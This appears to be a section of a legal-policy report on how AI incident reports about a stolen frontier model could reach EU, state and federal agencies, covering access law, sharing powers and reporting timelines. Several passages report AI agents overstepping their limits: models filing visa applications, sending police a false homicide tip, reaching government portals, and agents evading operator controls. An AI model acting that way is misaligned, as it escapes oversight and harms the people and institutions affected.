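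The courts give the Commission the most discretion when it withholds documents for security reasons. In *Sison v Council* (2007), a man whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of terrorism asked for the documents behind the decision. The Court of Justice held that institutions have wide discretion over the public-security exception, and that judges should intervene only for errors such as inadequate reasons or a manifest misjudgment. The Commission could rely on this exception to withhold a report of a recent theft by suspected state attackers.

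For commercial interests, much depends on whether the Commission may presume that disclosure would do harm:

- In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted the file of a cartel investigation so that it could sue the cartel's members. The Court let the Commission presume harm for the entire file, without examining each document. It relied partly on the special rules that limit access to cartel files.
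- In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the EU's medicines regulator from releasing a clinical study report. The Court refused to require a presumption of confidentiality, and held that the company had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it.

No EU court appears to have decided which approach fits an AI incident report. Once the Commission opens proceedings, the new limits on access to its file make the report look more like the cartel documents. Before proceedings open, the company should be ready to justify each passage it wants to keep secret. Secrecy would be easy to justify for an alarm setting but much harder for the bare fact that a theft occurred.

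The journalist may have a better chance of getting totals. In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the Court held that institutions don't have to create a new document for a requester, but that information they can extract from a database with ordinary search tools counts as an existing document. If the AI Office keeps its reports in such a database, she may be able to get a list of dates. The office could still object, as Cal OES might, that the dates would help thieves.

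### Routes to bodies that could respond

The AI Office can't investigate a foreign intelligence service. It can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model and, on a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act, urgently keep the model off the market. None of these powers affects the stolen copy. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act doesn't change that. A response to the theft therefore depends on the report reaching someone outside the AI Office.

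| Recipient | How the information could arrive | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authority | From the developer | A duty, but only "as appropriate" |
| National cyber response team | From the developer, under EU cybersecurity law | A duty if that law covers the developer, otherwise voluntary |
| National cyber response team | From the AI Office | Probably permitted; no duty |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | From a national response team | A duty in suitable cross-border cases |
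| ENISA | From the AI Office | Probably permitted; no duty |
| Europol | From national police or the AI Office | Permitted within Europol's mandate; no duty under the AI Act |
| National intelligence service | From its own government | National law decides; the AI Act provides no direct route |
| Regulator outside the EU | From the Commission or a member state | Permitted under a confidentiality arrangement |

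The best reporting route is through the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, rather than the AI Office. The directive requires companies in listed sectors to warn a national response team or authority within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and to say whether they suspect a malicious act. They must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The list includes cloud computing providers but not AI developers. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet may count as a cloud provider, though this is not settled. If it does, Commission rules from 2024 treat the exfiltration of trade secrets as a significant incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer would then have to report Version A within a day, to specialists in handling intrusions.

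A developer outside NIS2 can voluntarily notify a response team. The response team must tell ENISA and other affected member states about a significant incident where appropriate, particularly if it affects two or more countries. The AI Office has no comparable duty. A recital of the EU AI Act encourages the Commission to cooperate with ENISA, but it concerns the cybersecurity of AI systems generally and does not require anyone to forward incident reports.

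Europol can analyze information about cybercrime and connect investigations in different countries, but it can't arrest anyone and would depend on national police to act. A state attacker may also be beyond the reach of any European court. Intelligence services are better placed to work out who was responsible, but a report could reach them only through a member state's government. That route may be slow where the national AI authority is a consumer or telecommunications regulator. According to the omnibus recitals, member states were late in setting up their national arrangements.

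An official might also hesitate to share a report for a purpose other than enforcing the AI Act. Under the omnibus, information that the AI Office collects in certain investigations of AI systems can be used only for "the purpose of this Regulation". That limit doesn't cover Article 55 reports, but a cautious lawyer could see it as a sign of what lawmakers wanted. An older competition case suggests a compromise. In *Asociación Española de Banca Privada* (1992), the Court of Justice held that national authorities couldn't use information from a Commission investigation as evidence in their own cases, but could treat it as a reason to open an inquiry. By analogy, a response team that learned of the theft from the AI Office could call the company and collect the evidence itself.

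The omnibus left Article 78 unchanged, so it didn't widen these routes. The Commission has proposed a separate digital omnibus that would amend NIS2 and the privacy rules and let companies file several kinds of incident notice through one ENISA portal. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that this proposal still had to go through the legislative process. As proposed, the portal wouldn't cover Article 55 reports.

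Sharing with the United States is harder still. Article 78's provision on other countries covers only regulators, which rules out the FBI and probably Cal OES. The DFS office is a regulator, but a state one, and it would need a confidentiality arrangement first. In version A, the AI Office could therefore know for months about a theft in San Francisco without any office in Sacramento knowing, and have no clear way to tell them. The company can fix much of this by adding one sentence to the template's seventh field that allows the AI Office to pass the report to named agencies. Its consent would remove the objection about its own trade secrets, though officials would still have to consider national security and any criminal investigation.

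## Deciding whether a state office should pass a report on

California, New York and Illinois have given their receiving offices a clearer power to share incident reports than the AI Office has. Each office may send a report to other parts of government, including federal agencies, but does not have to. In version B, the official who opens the San Francisco company's report therefore has to decide whether to pass it on.

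### The three powers compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Cal OES or the Attorney General | DFS office | The emergency agency or the Attorney General |
| To whom | Legislature, Governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" |
| What | Incident reports and employees' reports | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports |
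| Listed reasons to share | None | Severity, ongoing risks, legal obligations, need to coordinate, availability of information | None |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | "Shall strongly consider" | "May consider, at its discretion" | "Shall strongly consider" |
| Telling the Attorney General | Optional | The office must consider it | The company files with the Attorney General directly |

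California's list of recipients, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, leaves out other states, city police and foreign governments. Cal OES could argue that naming some recipients doesn't forbid others, but a cautious lawyer would tell it to keep to the list. New York's wording is much broader, and would cover a police department in Ohio and arguably the AI Office in Brussels. Narayan has argued that New York could share reports nationwide without new legislation.

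The laws also differ in how much they encourage officials to share reports. The New York State Senate text lists the reasons for sharing first and makes considering the secrecy risks optional. California and Illinois require officials to think hard about the secrecy risks and give them no list of reasons to share. An official there who is nervous about making a mistake will find it easier to justify keeping the report than passing it on.

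The law can also be read to cover the risks of withholding a report. California's official must consider "any risks" related to public safety and national security, and withholding a report creates both kinds when a foreign intelligence service may be running a stolen model. The words "when transmitting reports" suggest that the drafters were thinking of the risks of sending. But an official who weighs the risks of sending against those of withholding is unlikely to be breaking the law, and this is the only sensible way to decide in the example theft.

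California's power also covers reports from employees, but Cal OES is not required to consider the risk of exposing the employee who wrote one. If an engineer had reported the theft, Cal OES should remove anything that identifies them before sending the report on. The Illinois General Assembly left employees' reports out of its transmission clause.

### What none of the laws provides

The three laws share the same gaps:

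- No duty to share. The offices must review a developer's report, but they can then file it away.
- No deadline. Under Congress's 2022 cyber incident law, CIRCIA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has 24 hours to make a report available to other appropriate federal agencies.
- No notice to the developer. The company may never learn who has its report. If it files an amended version in July, the agencies that received the May version won't get the correction unless someone forwards it.
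- No conditions on the recipient, such as a limit on who may read the report or what they may use it for.
- No right to object before the office sends the report.

The lack of a hearing before the report is shared is easy to defend, because a hearing could take weeks and the intruders would use the time. It is harder to justify excusing the office from telling the company afterwards, since that would take one email and an official could postpone it if investigators asked.

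Rules or agreements between agencies could fill most of these gaps. Cal OES's reporting page has nothing about when the office passes reports on or to whom. In New York, the DFS office may consider requiring "sharing plans and protocols", a phrase that could cover an agreement with the FBI or a plan that each developer must file. It is unclear whether the office has started work on either. The Illinois act doesn't mention a sharing procedure.

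The closest California law comes to a duty to share reports is the older statute governing Cal-CSIC, Cal OES's cybersecurity center. The center must coordinate closely with its counterpart in the federal Department of Homeland Security, "including sharing cyber threat information" that it receives from private companies. It must share in a way that preserves business confidentiality. These instructions are general and set no deadlines, and a bare incident report may contain no threat information to share. Still, an official who wanted to pass a report to the federal government could cite the statute.

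### A rule that could keep evidence from the FBI

A 2025 amendment to the same statute, AB 979, could have the opposite effect. By January 1, 2027, Cal-CSIC must write an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for companies to give the state information about threats. Technical indicators that a company shares under the playbook are confidential, and the state may pass them only to state employees and approved state contractors, "notwithstanding any other law".

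The FBI's representative in Cal-CSIC is a federal employee, so if the San Francisco company sent its server logs to the state under the playbook, Cal-CSIC apparently couldn't show them to the FBI. SB 53 does let Cal OES send the FBI the incident report itself. The legislature's finding for this restriction is about protecting the state's own computer systems, so legislators probably weren't thinking of stolen model weights. The company can avoid the problem by giving the logs to the FBI directly.

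The playbook could also matter in version A. It must include mandatory procedures for vendors that provide AI services to the state, covering known threats and vulnerabilities in those services. If a California agency had bought access to the stolen model, the company might have to tell the state about the theft even though nobody had been hurt. Again, the state could not pass the technical indicators to a federal agency.

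### An order of decisions

Suppose the company files the adequate draft with all three states on May 5, 2027. An official could take the decisions in this order:

1. Decide whether anyone is still in danger. The thieves have used the model once and the company can't recall it, so the answer is yes. The official calls the FBI that day and reads out the suspicion about a foreign government, the offer of evidence and the company's telephone number. The paperwork can follow.
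2. Work out who can do something that the office can't. In version B that means the FBI and CISA. A legislative committee can't do anything about the intruders this week.
3. Decide how much each recipient needs. An investigator who will question the company's engineers needs the whole report. A hospital checking its network needs only technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers.
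4. Remove what that recipient doesn't need, and only then weigh the secrecy risks. Sending the complete file may look dangerous when sending two lines from it would not.
5. Get a promise of confidentiality, in writing if there is time.
6. Send the information, record what went where and why, and tell the company unless investigators ask for a delay.

The first step is the easiest to miss because three offices have the same report, and each may assume that another has called. An official can settle this by asking the company whom it has told. If the company has already spoken to the FBI, a second call wastes only ten minutes.

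California's Cal-CSIC has an incident response team that helps police agencies with cybercrime investigations, so someone there should recognize the value of the offer of evidence. DFS, a financial regulator with a new and very small AI office, may not have anyone like that, so its best plan is probably to choose an FBI contact before the first report arrives.

The table applies the later steps to version B.

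| Recipient | What it gets | What the official removes | Promise of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | The whole report | Nothing | Spoken on the first call, then written |
| CISA | Technical indicators, preferably straight from the company | The names of the developer and the hospital, unless CISA needs to call them | Written, if the state sends them |
| State health department | A warning that attackers may target hospital equipment, with any indicators | The developer, the hospital and the suspected government | Written |
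| Hospitals and other developers | A Cal-CSIC alert describing the attack method | Anything that would help the thieves | None |
| Attorney General | The dates of the theft, its discovery and the filing | Technical details, unless there are signs of a violation | Written |
| Governor | A one-page summary | Technical details | Written |
| Legislature | Nothing yet | | Written, before any later briefing |

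Indicators will usually have to come from the company, since the adequate draft contains none. Cal OES already sends cyber alerts to federal, state, local and tribal governments and shares them with private-sector partners, so it can alert hospitals without sending them the report. Several hundred hospitals could not be relied on to keep the alert secret, even if they promised to, so the official should write it on the assumption that the thieves will read it. Before publishing a server address, the official should ask the FBI whether doing so would ruin its investigation.

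If the hospital is in a fourth state, that state's police may want the report too. New York can send it directly, but California would do better to go through the FBI. In either case, the official should first check whether the other state's public-records law protects the report.

A written promise can be short:

> We will use this report to investigate the theft, warn people at risk and prevent further attacks. Only the staff listed below will read it. We will ask you before giving it to anyone else, unless a life is in danger. If someone requests it under a public-records law or by subpoena, we will tell you within one working day and before we release anything.

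In California, a suitably worded written promise also helps keep the report exempt from public-records requests. But an agency can't promise to disobey a court order or its own records law. The promise in the example also limits the recipient to certain uses, which don't include suing the developer, so an Attorney General is unlikely to sign it in that form.

### Using a report against the company that filed it

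None of the three state laws stops an Attorney General from using an incident report in a case against the developer. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, including its ban on misleading statements. A company can't refuse to file by invoking the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which protects people but not corporations. In court, the state could generally introduce the report as the company's own statement.

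A lawyer could use the adequate draft to check whether the company met its deadline, because it gives the date on which the hospital's investigators provided their evidence. The lawyer could also compare the draft with the company's safety framework and ask whether the company had kept its promises. The draft wouldn't prove a violation, because it leaves out how the intruders got in. The Attorney General would have to find that out separately.

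CIRCIA bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company, or taking enforcement action against it, with information they obtained solely through the company's report to CISA. Regulators can still act on the same facts if they obtain them with their own subpoena. Agencies may also use the reports to prosecute the attackers and to develop cybersecurity regulations.

A company that hides an incident loses much of this protection. CISA can subpoena the company and may pass what it learns to prosecutors or regulators. Under the state laws, a company that reports avoids the penalty for not reporting, but the state makes no promise about how it will use the facts.

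CIRCIA may not help in the example theft. It covers companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and its reporting duty depends on a rule that CISA had not issued by its October 2025 deadline. Even if the San Francisco company filed a protected federal report, California and New York could still freely use their own copies of the state report.

CIRCIA lifts its ban on using reports in enforcement for any government that expressly lets companies meet that government's reporting duty by filing with CISA. If Cal OES accepted CIRCIA reports as a substitute for state reports, California might gain the right to use them in enforcement. A developer that filed with CISA to get CIRCIA's protection could therefore lose it.

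An older federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects technical indicators in a similar way. The findings in AB 979 list preservation of legal privilege and a "prohibition on use in regulatory enforcement" among the Act's protections. Some of the Act's protections extend to indicators shared with a state. If the Act is in force when the company hands over its server addresses, the company should follow the Act's procedures.

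### How California investigated OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows how an enforcer can gather facts when there is no incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI 47 days later, on November 16.

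OpenAI told the office during the investigation that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two totals may not cover exactly the same kind of event, but the gap is large.

The office got much less detail than it wanted. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and refused to provide details about all the incidents it knew of.

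OpenAI disputes that account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quoted a company spokesperson who said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had also sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations by September 30. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

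The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. Xinhua reported that the state wants orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. A developer that files every report on time can therefore still face a lawsuit under older laws, and its reports could be evidence.

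Facts the Attorney General obtains by subpoena have one protection that incident reports lack. California makes it a misdemeanor for an officer to disclose private business information gathered through this kind of investigation, except in court and a few other settings. But the information can become public if the state sues, as the figure of 80 incidents did when the state filed its complaint.

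For a theft of model weights, 47 days is far too long, because an agency that wants to trace the thieves needs the company's help in the first few days. A subpoena can still establish months later what the company knew and whether it told the truth.

### Should the enforcer receive the reports?

Of the three states, only Illinois sends reports straight to the official who can sue over them.

The main reason to keep the enforcer separate is that companies would otherwise disclose less. A company lawyer who knows that the state's litigators will read the report on the day it arrives will cut any sentence that isn't required. In the adequate draft, those are the sentences most likely to get the FBI involved. Companies would disclose even less by phone, because engineers can't speak freely to an official whose colleague may be preparing a lawsuit. If the state's account of OpenAI's subpoena responses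 is right, they show how little a company volunteers once it expects to be sued.

The opposing argument is that companies have reasons to keep quiet whoever receives the report, and only an Attorney General can seek penalties when they do. An Attorney General who never sees the reports can't tell which ones are late or misleading, and an emergency agency that depends on developers' goodwill may be slow to refer them for penalties. The OpenAI case can also be read as support for this view, since the public learned of the 80 incidents from the Attorney General and not from Cal OES. In a statement quoted by Duball, Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable".

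The offices that receive reports in California and New York are also less separate from their states' Attorneys General than they appear. Both offices can pass reports on. In addition, California's Attorney General has a representative in Cal-CSIC, and New York's office must consider sending each report to the state's Attorney General. A company lawyer in either state would be unwise to assume that only the receiving office will read a report.

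Limiting how a report can be used would probably do more for candor than choosing which office receives it. A state could bar its Attorney General from using an incident report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to prove that the report was late or misleading. The Attorney General could still subpoena the underlying facts, as Bonta did without any report. This rule would matter most in Illinois.

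## Getting a report to agencies that can act against a foreign state

If a state official calls the FBI on May 5, 2027, the day the San Francisco company files its version B reports, the call comes 85 days after the intruders entered the network. The company could have called in February, but the state AI laws didn't require it to, and in version A they never do. So a federal agency will probably learn of the theft while the evidence is fresh only if the company chooses to tell it.

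### What each agency can do

PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents, divides the federal response among agencies. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps victims and likely targets protect their networks, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence about the attacker. Other agencies can act once someone identifies who was responsible.

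| Agency | What it can do | What it needs | When the information loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Get warrants, copy servers, warn other victims | Server addresses, login records, the intruders' tools, time with the engineers | Hours to weeks |
| CISA | Publish alerts and help others search their networks | The attack method and technical indicators | Days to weeks |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Watch the attackers' networks abroad and help identify them | Addresses, tools, times of activity, a way to recognize the stolen file | Days for addresses, years for tools |
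| Cyber Command | Disrupt the attackers' servers abroad | Current intelligence on where those servers are | Days |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test what the stolen model can do | The exact model and the developer's own test results | Months |
| Justice Department | Charge the thieves | Evidence that will stand up in court | Years |
| Treasury | Freeze assets and ban business with those responsible | Names, and a solid case that they did it | Years |

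The FBI should usually get the first call because the evidence it needs disappears fastest. An agent can require a hosting company to preserve its records for 90 days while the agent applies for a warrant. But hosting companies often delete their logs within weeks, and a preservation request can't recover them. If the server is abroad, the FBI needs help from that country's police, which takes longer.

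None of these agencies is likely to get the weights back. Once the thieves had the file on their rented server, they could have sent it onward within minutes. By the time the engineer noticed the traffic, there were probably several copies. Cyber Command could take a server offline, but it couldn't know that it had destroyed the last copy.

The agencies can still find out who has the model, look for other victims and make the model harder to use. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no power to investigate a theft, but it could tell hospital security teams and the intelligence agencies what the model can do once someone has trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict sales of American chips to a company running the stolen copy.

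The NSA's contribution may depend partly on Congress. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported that Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies, expired earlier in 2026. The program can keep running until March 2027, when its last court certification ends. An NSA analyst who got the server addresses after that might have to rely on other sources.

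The Sony Pictures hack gives a rough idea of how quickly the US government acts against a foreign state. Hackers crippled the company's network on November 24, 2014. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea 25 days later, and the Treasury announced sanctions two weeks after that. The Justice Department didn't announce charges until September 2018, against a North Korean programmer who was beyond the reach of American courts.

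Warnings can travel much faster. On December 8, 2020, the security firm FireEye disclosed that state hackers had stolen its hacking tools and said it was working with the FBI. Its investigators then traced the break-in to a corrupted software update from another company, SolarWinds. FireEye published that finding on December 13, and CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the software the same night. About 18,000 organizations had installed the update, and most of them would not have known anything was wrong if FireEye had kept the theft secret.

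### Timing the three routes

The count in the table starts on February 9, when the intruders entered the network. On February 15 the company concluded that someone had probably copied the weights, and on May 3 it learned of the probable link to the hospital.

| Route | Version A | Version B | Days since the intrusion in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office to a federal agency | Never starts | May 5 at the earliest; May 18 or later if the office waits for a California report filed on the last day | 85, or at least 98 |
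| Developer to law enforcement under the 24-hour duty | Doesn't apply | By May 4, if more injuries seem imminent | 84 |
| Developer to the FBI or CISA by choice | February 15 | February 15 | 6 |

The first two routes are slow because both begin only after an injury, and by then the attackers have had the weights for 12 weeks. Shorter legal deadlines wouldn't help much. If New York cut its deadline from 72 hours to one, the FBI might still not hear of the theft until day 83.

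A call on February 15 would have come 64 days before the hospital attack. It might not have protected the patients. The FBI might have found the attackers' other servers or nothing at all, and CISA would have had no particular reason to warn hospitals rather than banks or power companies. But the FBI would at least have had a chance to preserve the hosting company's records, and the contractor's other clients could have checked their networks.

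A company may not alert the government on the day it first suspects an incident. Anthropic found in late September 2026 that models it was testing had filed 20 applications on the State Department's public visa website, one in May and 19 in August. It told the department on October 8, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Another of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the police learned of this in early October and criticized the delay. Most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed anything. Neither incident involved a theft, so the delay did less harm than it would have after one.

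The second route lets the developer choose which authority to tell. The developer should decide in advance to call the FBI's San Francisco office, and keep the number somewhere intruders can't read or delete it.

Several leading AI developers have a fourth route through their Defense Department contracts. Contractors must report certain cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours of discovering them. The rule is meant to protect the department's information, so it might not cover the theft of a commercial model from a separate network. The company's lawyers should check in February whether it does, because the rule could make the voluntary call mandatory.

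### Cal-CSIC and its partners

California sensibly put its reporting portal at Cal-CSIC, which is by law the "central organizing hub" of the state government's cybersecurity work and coordinates information sharing, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters' *SB 833* page. Its partners include the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard, California's Military Department and the State Threat Assessment Center, which analyzes intelligence on threats to the state. An analyst who opened the company's report could ask the FBI's representative about it the same day.

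Having a representative in the center doesn't give the FBI access to the portal, and Cal OES has no duty to tell the FBI about a report. Critical safety incidents are so rare that the person on duty may never have seen one.

An early draft of SB 833, a bill about AI in critical infrastructure, proposed more specific rules for a different kind of report. It would have required some reports to reach Cal OES within four hours if there was an ongoing urgent threat, and would have let the office authorize public or private bodies to receive information about individual events. A later version dropped the reporting system, and a committee held the bill in August 2026.

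The portal's location makes federal sharing likely for a report like the adequate draft, because Cal-CSIC's staff should know what to do with the report's offer of evidence. Sharing is possible but less likely for a report that contains only the four items, because the analyst would have to suspect a state attacker without being told about one.

Cal-CSIC is better equipped to spread a warning afterwards. Through the center, Cal OES pays for California's public bodies to join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where state and local governments exchange cyber alerts. A public hospital that had joined could receive a description of the attack method through this network, but private hospitals would need another channel.

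### A financial regulator as the first stop

New York's DFS office has no comparable group of federal partners. The state does have bodies with closer ties to the FBI, including the State Police's intelligence center and a Joint Security Operations Center in Brooklyn, which the governor announced in 2022 to pool threat information across levels of government. The RAISE Act lets the DFS office send them a report. But passing a report through another body takes time, and an official who sends it to the State Police may feel he has done his part.

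A financial regulator may be able to handle a foreign intelligence operation. Within a week of the SolarWinds hack becoming public, the Department of Financial Services alerted its banks and insurers and asked those affected to report back. But the department has mostly used incident notices to supervise companies it licenses, and it doesn't license AI developers or hospitals.

New York can therefore share reports with federal agencies but is less likely to do so than California, at least until the office makes a standing arrangement. The office could simply agree with the FBI to send any report mentioning stolen weights to a named agent on the day it arrives, whether or not the developer suspects a foreign state. Its small staff would then not have to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

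### Legal cover for a voluntary call

A company doesn't need special permission to report a crime against itself, but its lawyers will still ask what happens to the information and whether anyone can sue over the disclosure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 answers most of those questions when it is in force.

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which it defines broadly to include the address of a malicious server, a method of getting past a security control, and a description of the information that intruders took. The company could use the Act to tell CISA that the thieves had used a contractor's login to copy 1.1 terabytes of weights. The Act doesn't cover counsel's opinion about who was at fault. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, which might include the name of the engineer whose login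 the thieves used.

For indicators that a company shares under the Act:

- The company keeps any legal privilege and trade-secret protection.
- Public-records laws don't reach them, even in a state office's files.
- Federal agencies may use them only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing serious bodily harm, and prosecuting espionage or trade-secret theft.
- Companies can exchange them with competitors without breaking antitrust law.
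- Nobody can sue the company for having shared them, if it followed the Act's procedures.

To get immunity from suit when sharing indicators with the federal government, a company generally has to send them through the system that the Department of Homeland Security set up for this purpose. It can then discuss the same indicators with the FBI and keep its immunity. If it gives them to the FBI first, it keeps the other protections but not the immunity. An engineer can send the indicators to CISA and the company can call the FBI a few minutes later. If the system is down, the company shouldn't delay the call, because few people would have grounds to sue over a report to the FBI. The immunity covers only the sharing, so the injured patients could still sue the company for failing to protect its weights.

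Nobody can count on the Act being in force. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November and has since relied on short extensions. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses by late November 2026, while Matishak wrote of "a handful". A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On December 8, House leaders introduced another stopgap that would extend the Act to March 19, 2027.

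*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter from 35 business groups asking for the Act to be extended by ten years. The Trump administration also wants a long renewal. The House included the ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate's version leaves it out. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused to support a long extension without new limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to replace him.

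If the December stopgap becomes law and Congress does nothing more, the Act will protect indicators that the company shares on February 15 but not those it shares on May 5. Indicators shared while the Act is in force keep their protection after it expires, which is another reason to call early. During a lapse, the company can still talk to the FBI and rely on the ordinary exemptions in federal records law, but it would lose the antitrust protection at a time when it might want to exchange information with other developers.

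### Thefts that companies did and did not report

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

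According to the newspaper, executives saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company sees only its own servers, while the FBI and NSA can compare the hacker's methods with those in other cases. A company that calls the FBI only after deciding that a foreign state was responsible is doing the hardest part of the investigation with less evidence than the agencies have. None of today's state AI laws would have required a report, because no model weights were taken and nobody was hurt.

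Google handled a more serious theft differently in January 2010. It announced that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies, and that it was warning those companies and working with American authorities. Google also referred a later theft to law enforcement, after discovering in December 2023 that one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, had copied confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers. The FBI searched his home the next month, prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Ding was in California, which made the case far easier than one against a foreign intelligence officer.

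As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced referring a theft of frontier model weights to a federal agency. In the closest recent case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude accounts to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic said it had closed the accounts, told the victims and worked with the authorities. Because Anthropic was running the model, it could see what the attackers were doing and cut them off, which it could not have done if they had been using a stolen copy.

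In the wave of incidents in the second half of 2026, the intruders were the developers' own systems. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that reached an Australian Medicare statistics portal and several American government websites. The lack of a publicly known theft of model weights isn't strong evidence that none has happened, because a company and the FBI can both keep an investigation quiet for years.

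### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on September 29, 2026. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. All of that reporting stays between the company and its auditors, and none of the four measures requires a company to tell the FBI or NSA about stolen weights.

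Ten days later the administration went further. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded to Anthropic's visa applications with a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It called this "not optional" and told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The statement cited no statute, and Curi and colleagues pointed out that it named no penalty for staying silent. A theft of weights is arguably an incident involving a model, but the task force was reacting to models that had misbehaved.

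The details are still missing. Hoefer reported that the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and hacks. Such a process would suit the example theft much better than any state portal. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on the group's first meeting in October. If the 120 days began then, they would end in mid-February 2027, about when the company discovers the theft, so the new federal process might or might not be ready for it to use.

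One big advantage of reporting to the task force is that Jay Clayton, one of its leaders, is also the Director of National Intelligence, so a report could reach the intelligence agencies without passing through a state office or even the FBI. Its approach to secrecy is less reassuring, because it told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public." That expectation is reasonable for a false police tip, but after a theft by a foreign intelligence service, an immediate public announcement would prompt the thieves to change servers.

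Federal guidance on incidents also concentrates on misbehaving models. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that the guidance treats the AI system as the source of a control incident, and a computer system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. In the example theft, the model is the target. The guidance creates channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A developer could sensibly use the same contacts to report a theft, although the guidance wasn't written for that purpose.

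Earlier federal policy recognized the danger of theft but created no duty to report it. A June 2026 executive order called for protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (quoted in EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Its main measures include a cybersecurity clearinghouse and voluntary reviews of models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The government's 2025 plan for AI had recommended a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could exchange information on threats to AI systems (reproduced in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

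Developers' published frameworks don't ensure that an agency learns of a stolen model. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to notify a government body when a model needed more than its basic level of protection. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so a developer could keep either one without reporting that someone had stolen the model. Developers could usefully add a sentence stating which agency they will call if they suspect a theft, and how soon. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer would then have to follow that promise.

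### Bills in Congress

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that Congress could create an incident-reporting system for AI, and several proposals would do so. Whether the FRONTIER Act or the draft Great American AI Act would help with the example theft depends on whether a theft counts as a reportable incident before anyone is hurt, whether the receiving agency must tell the FBI and NSA, and whether the report is exempt from public-records requests.

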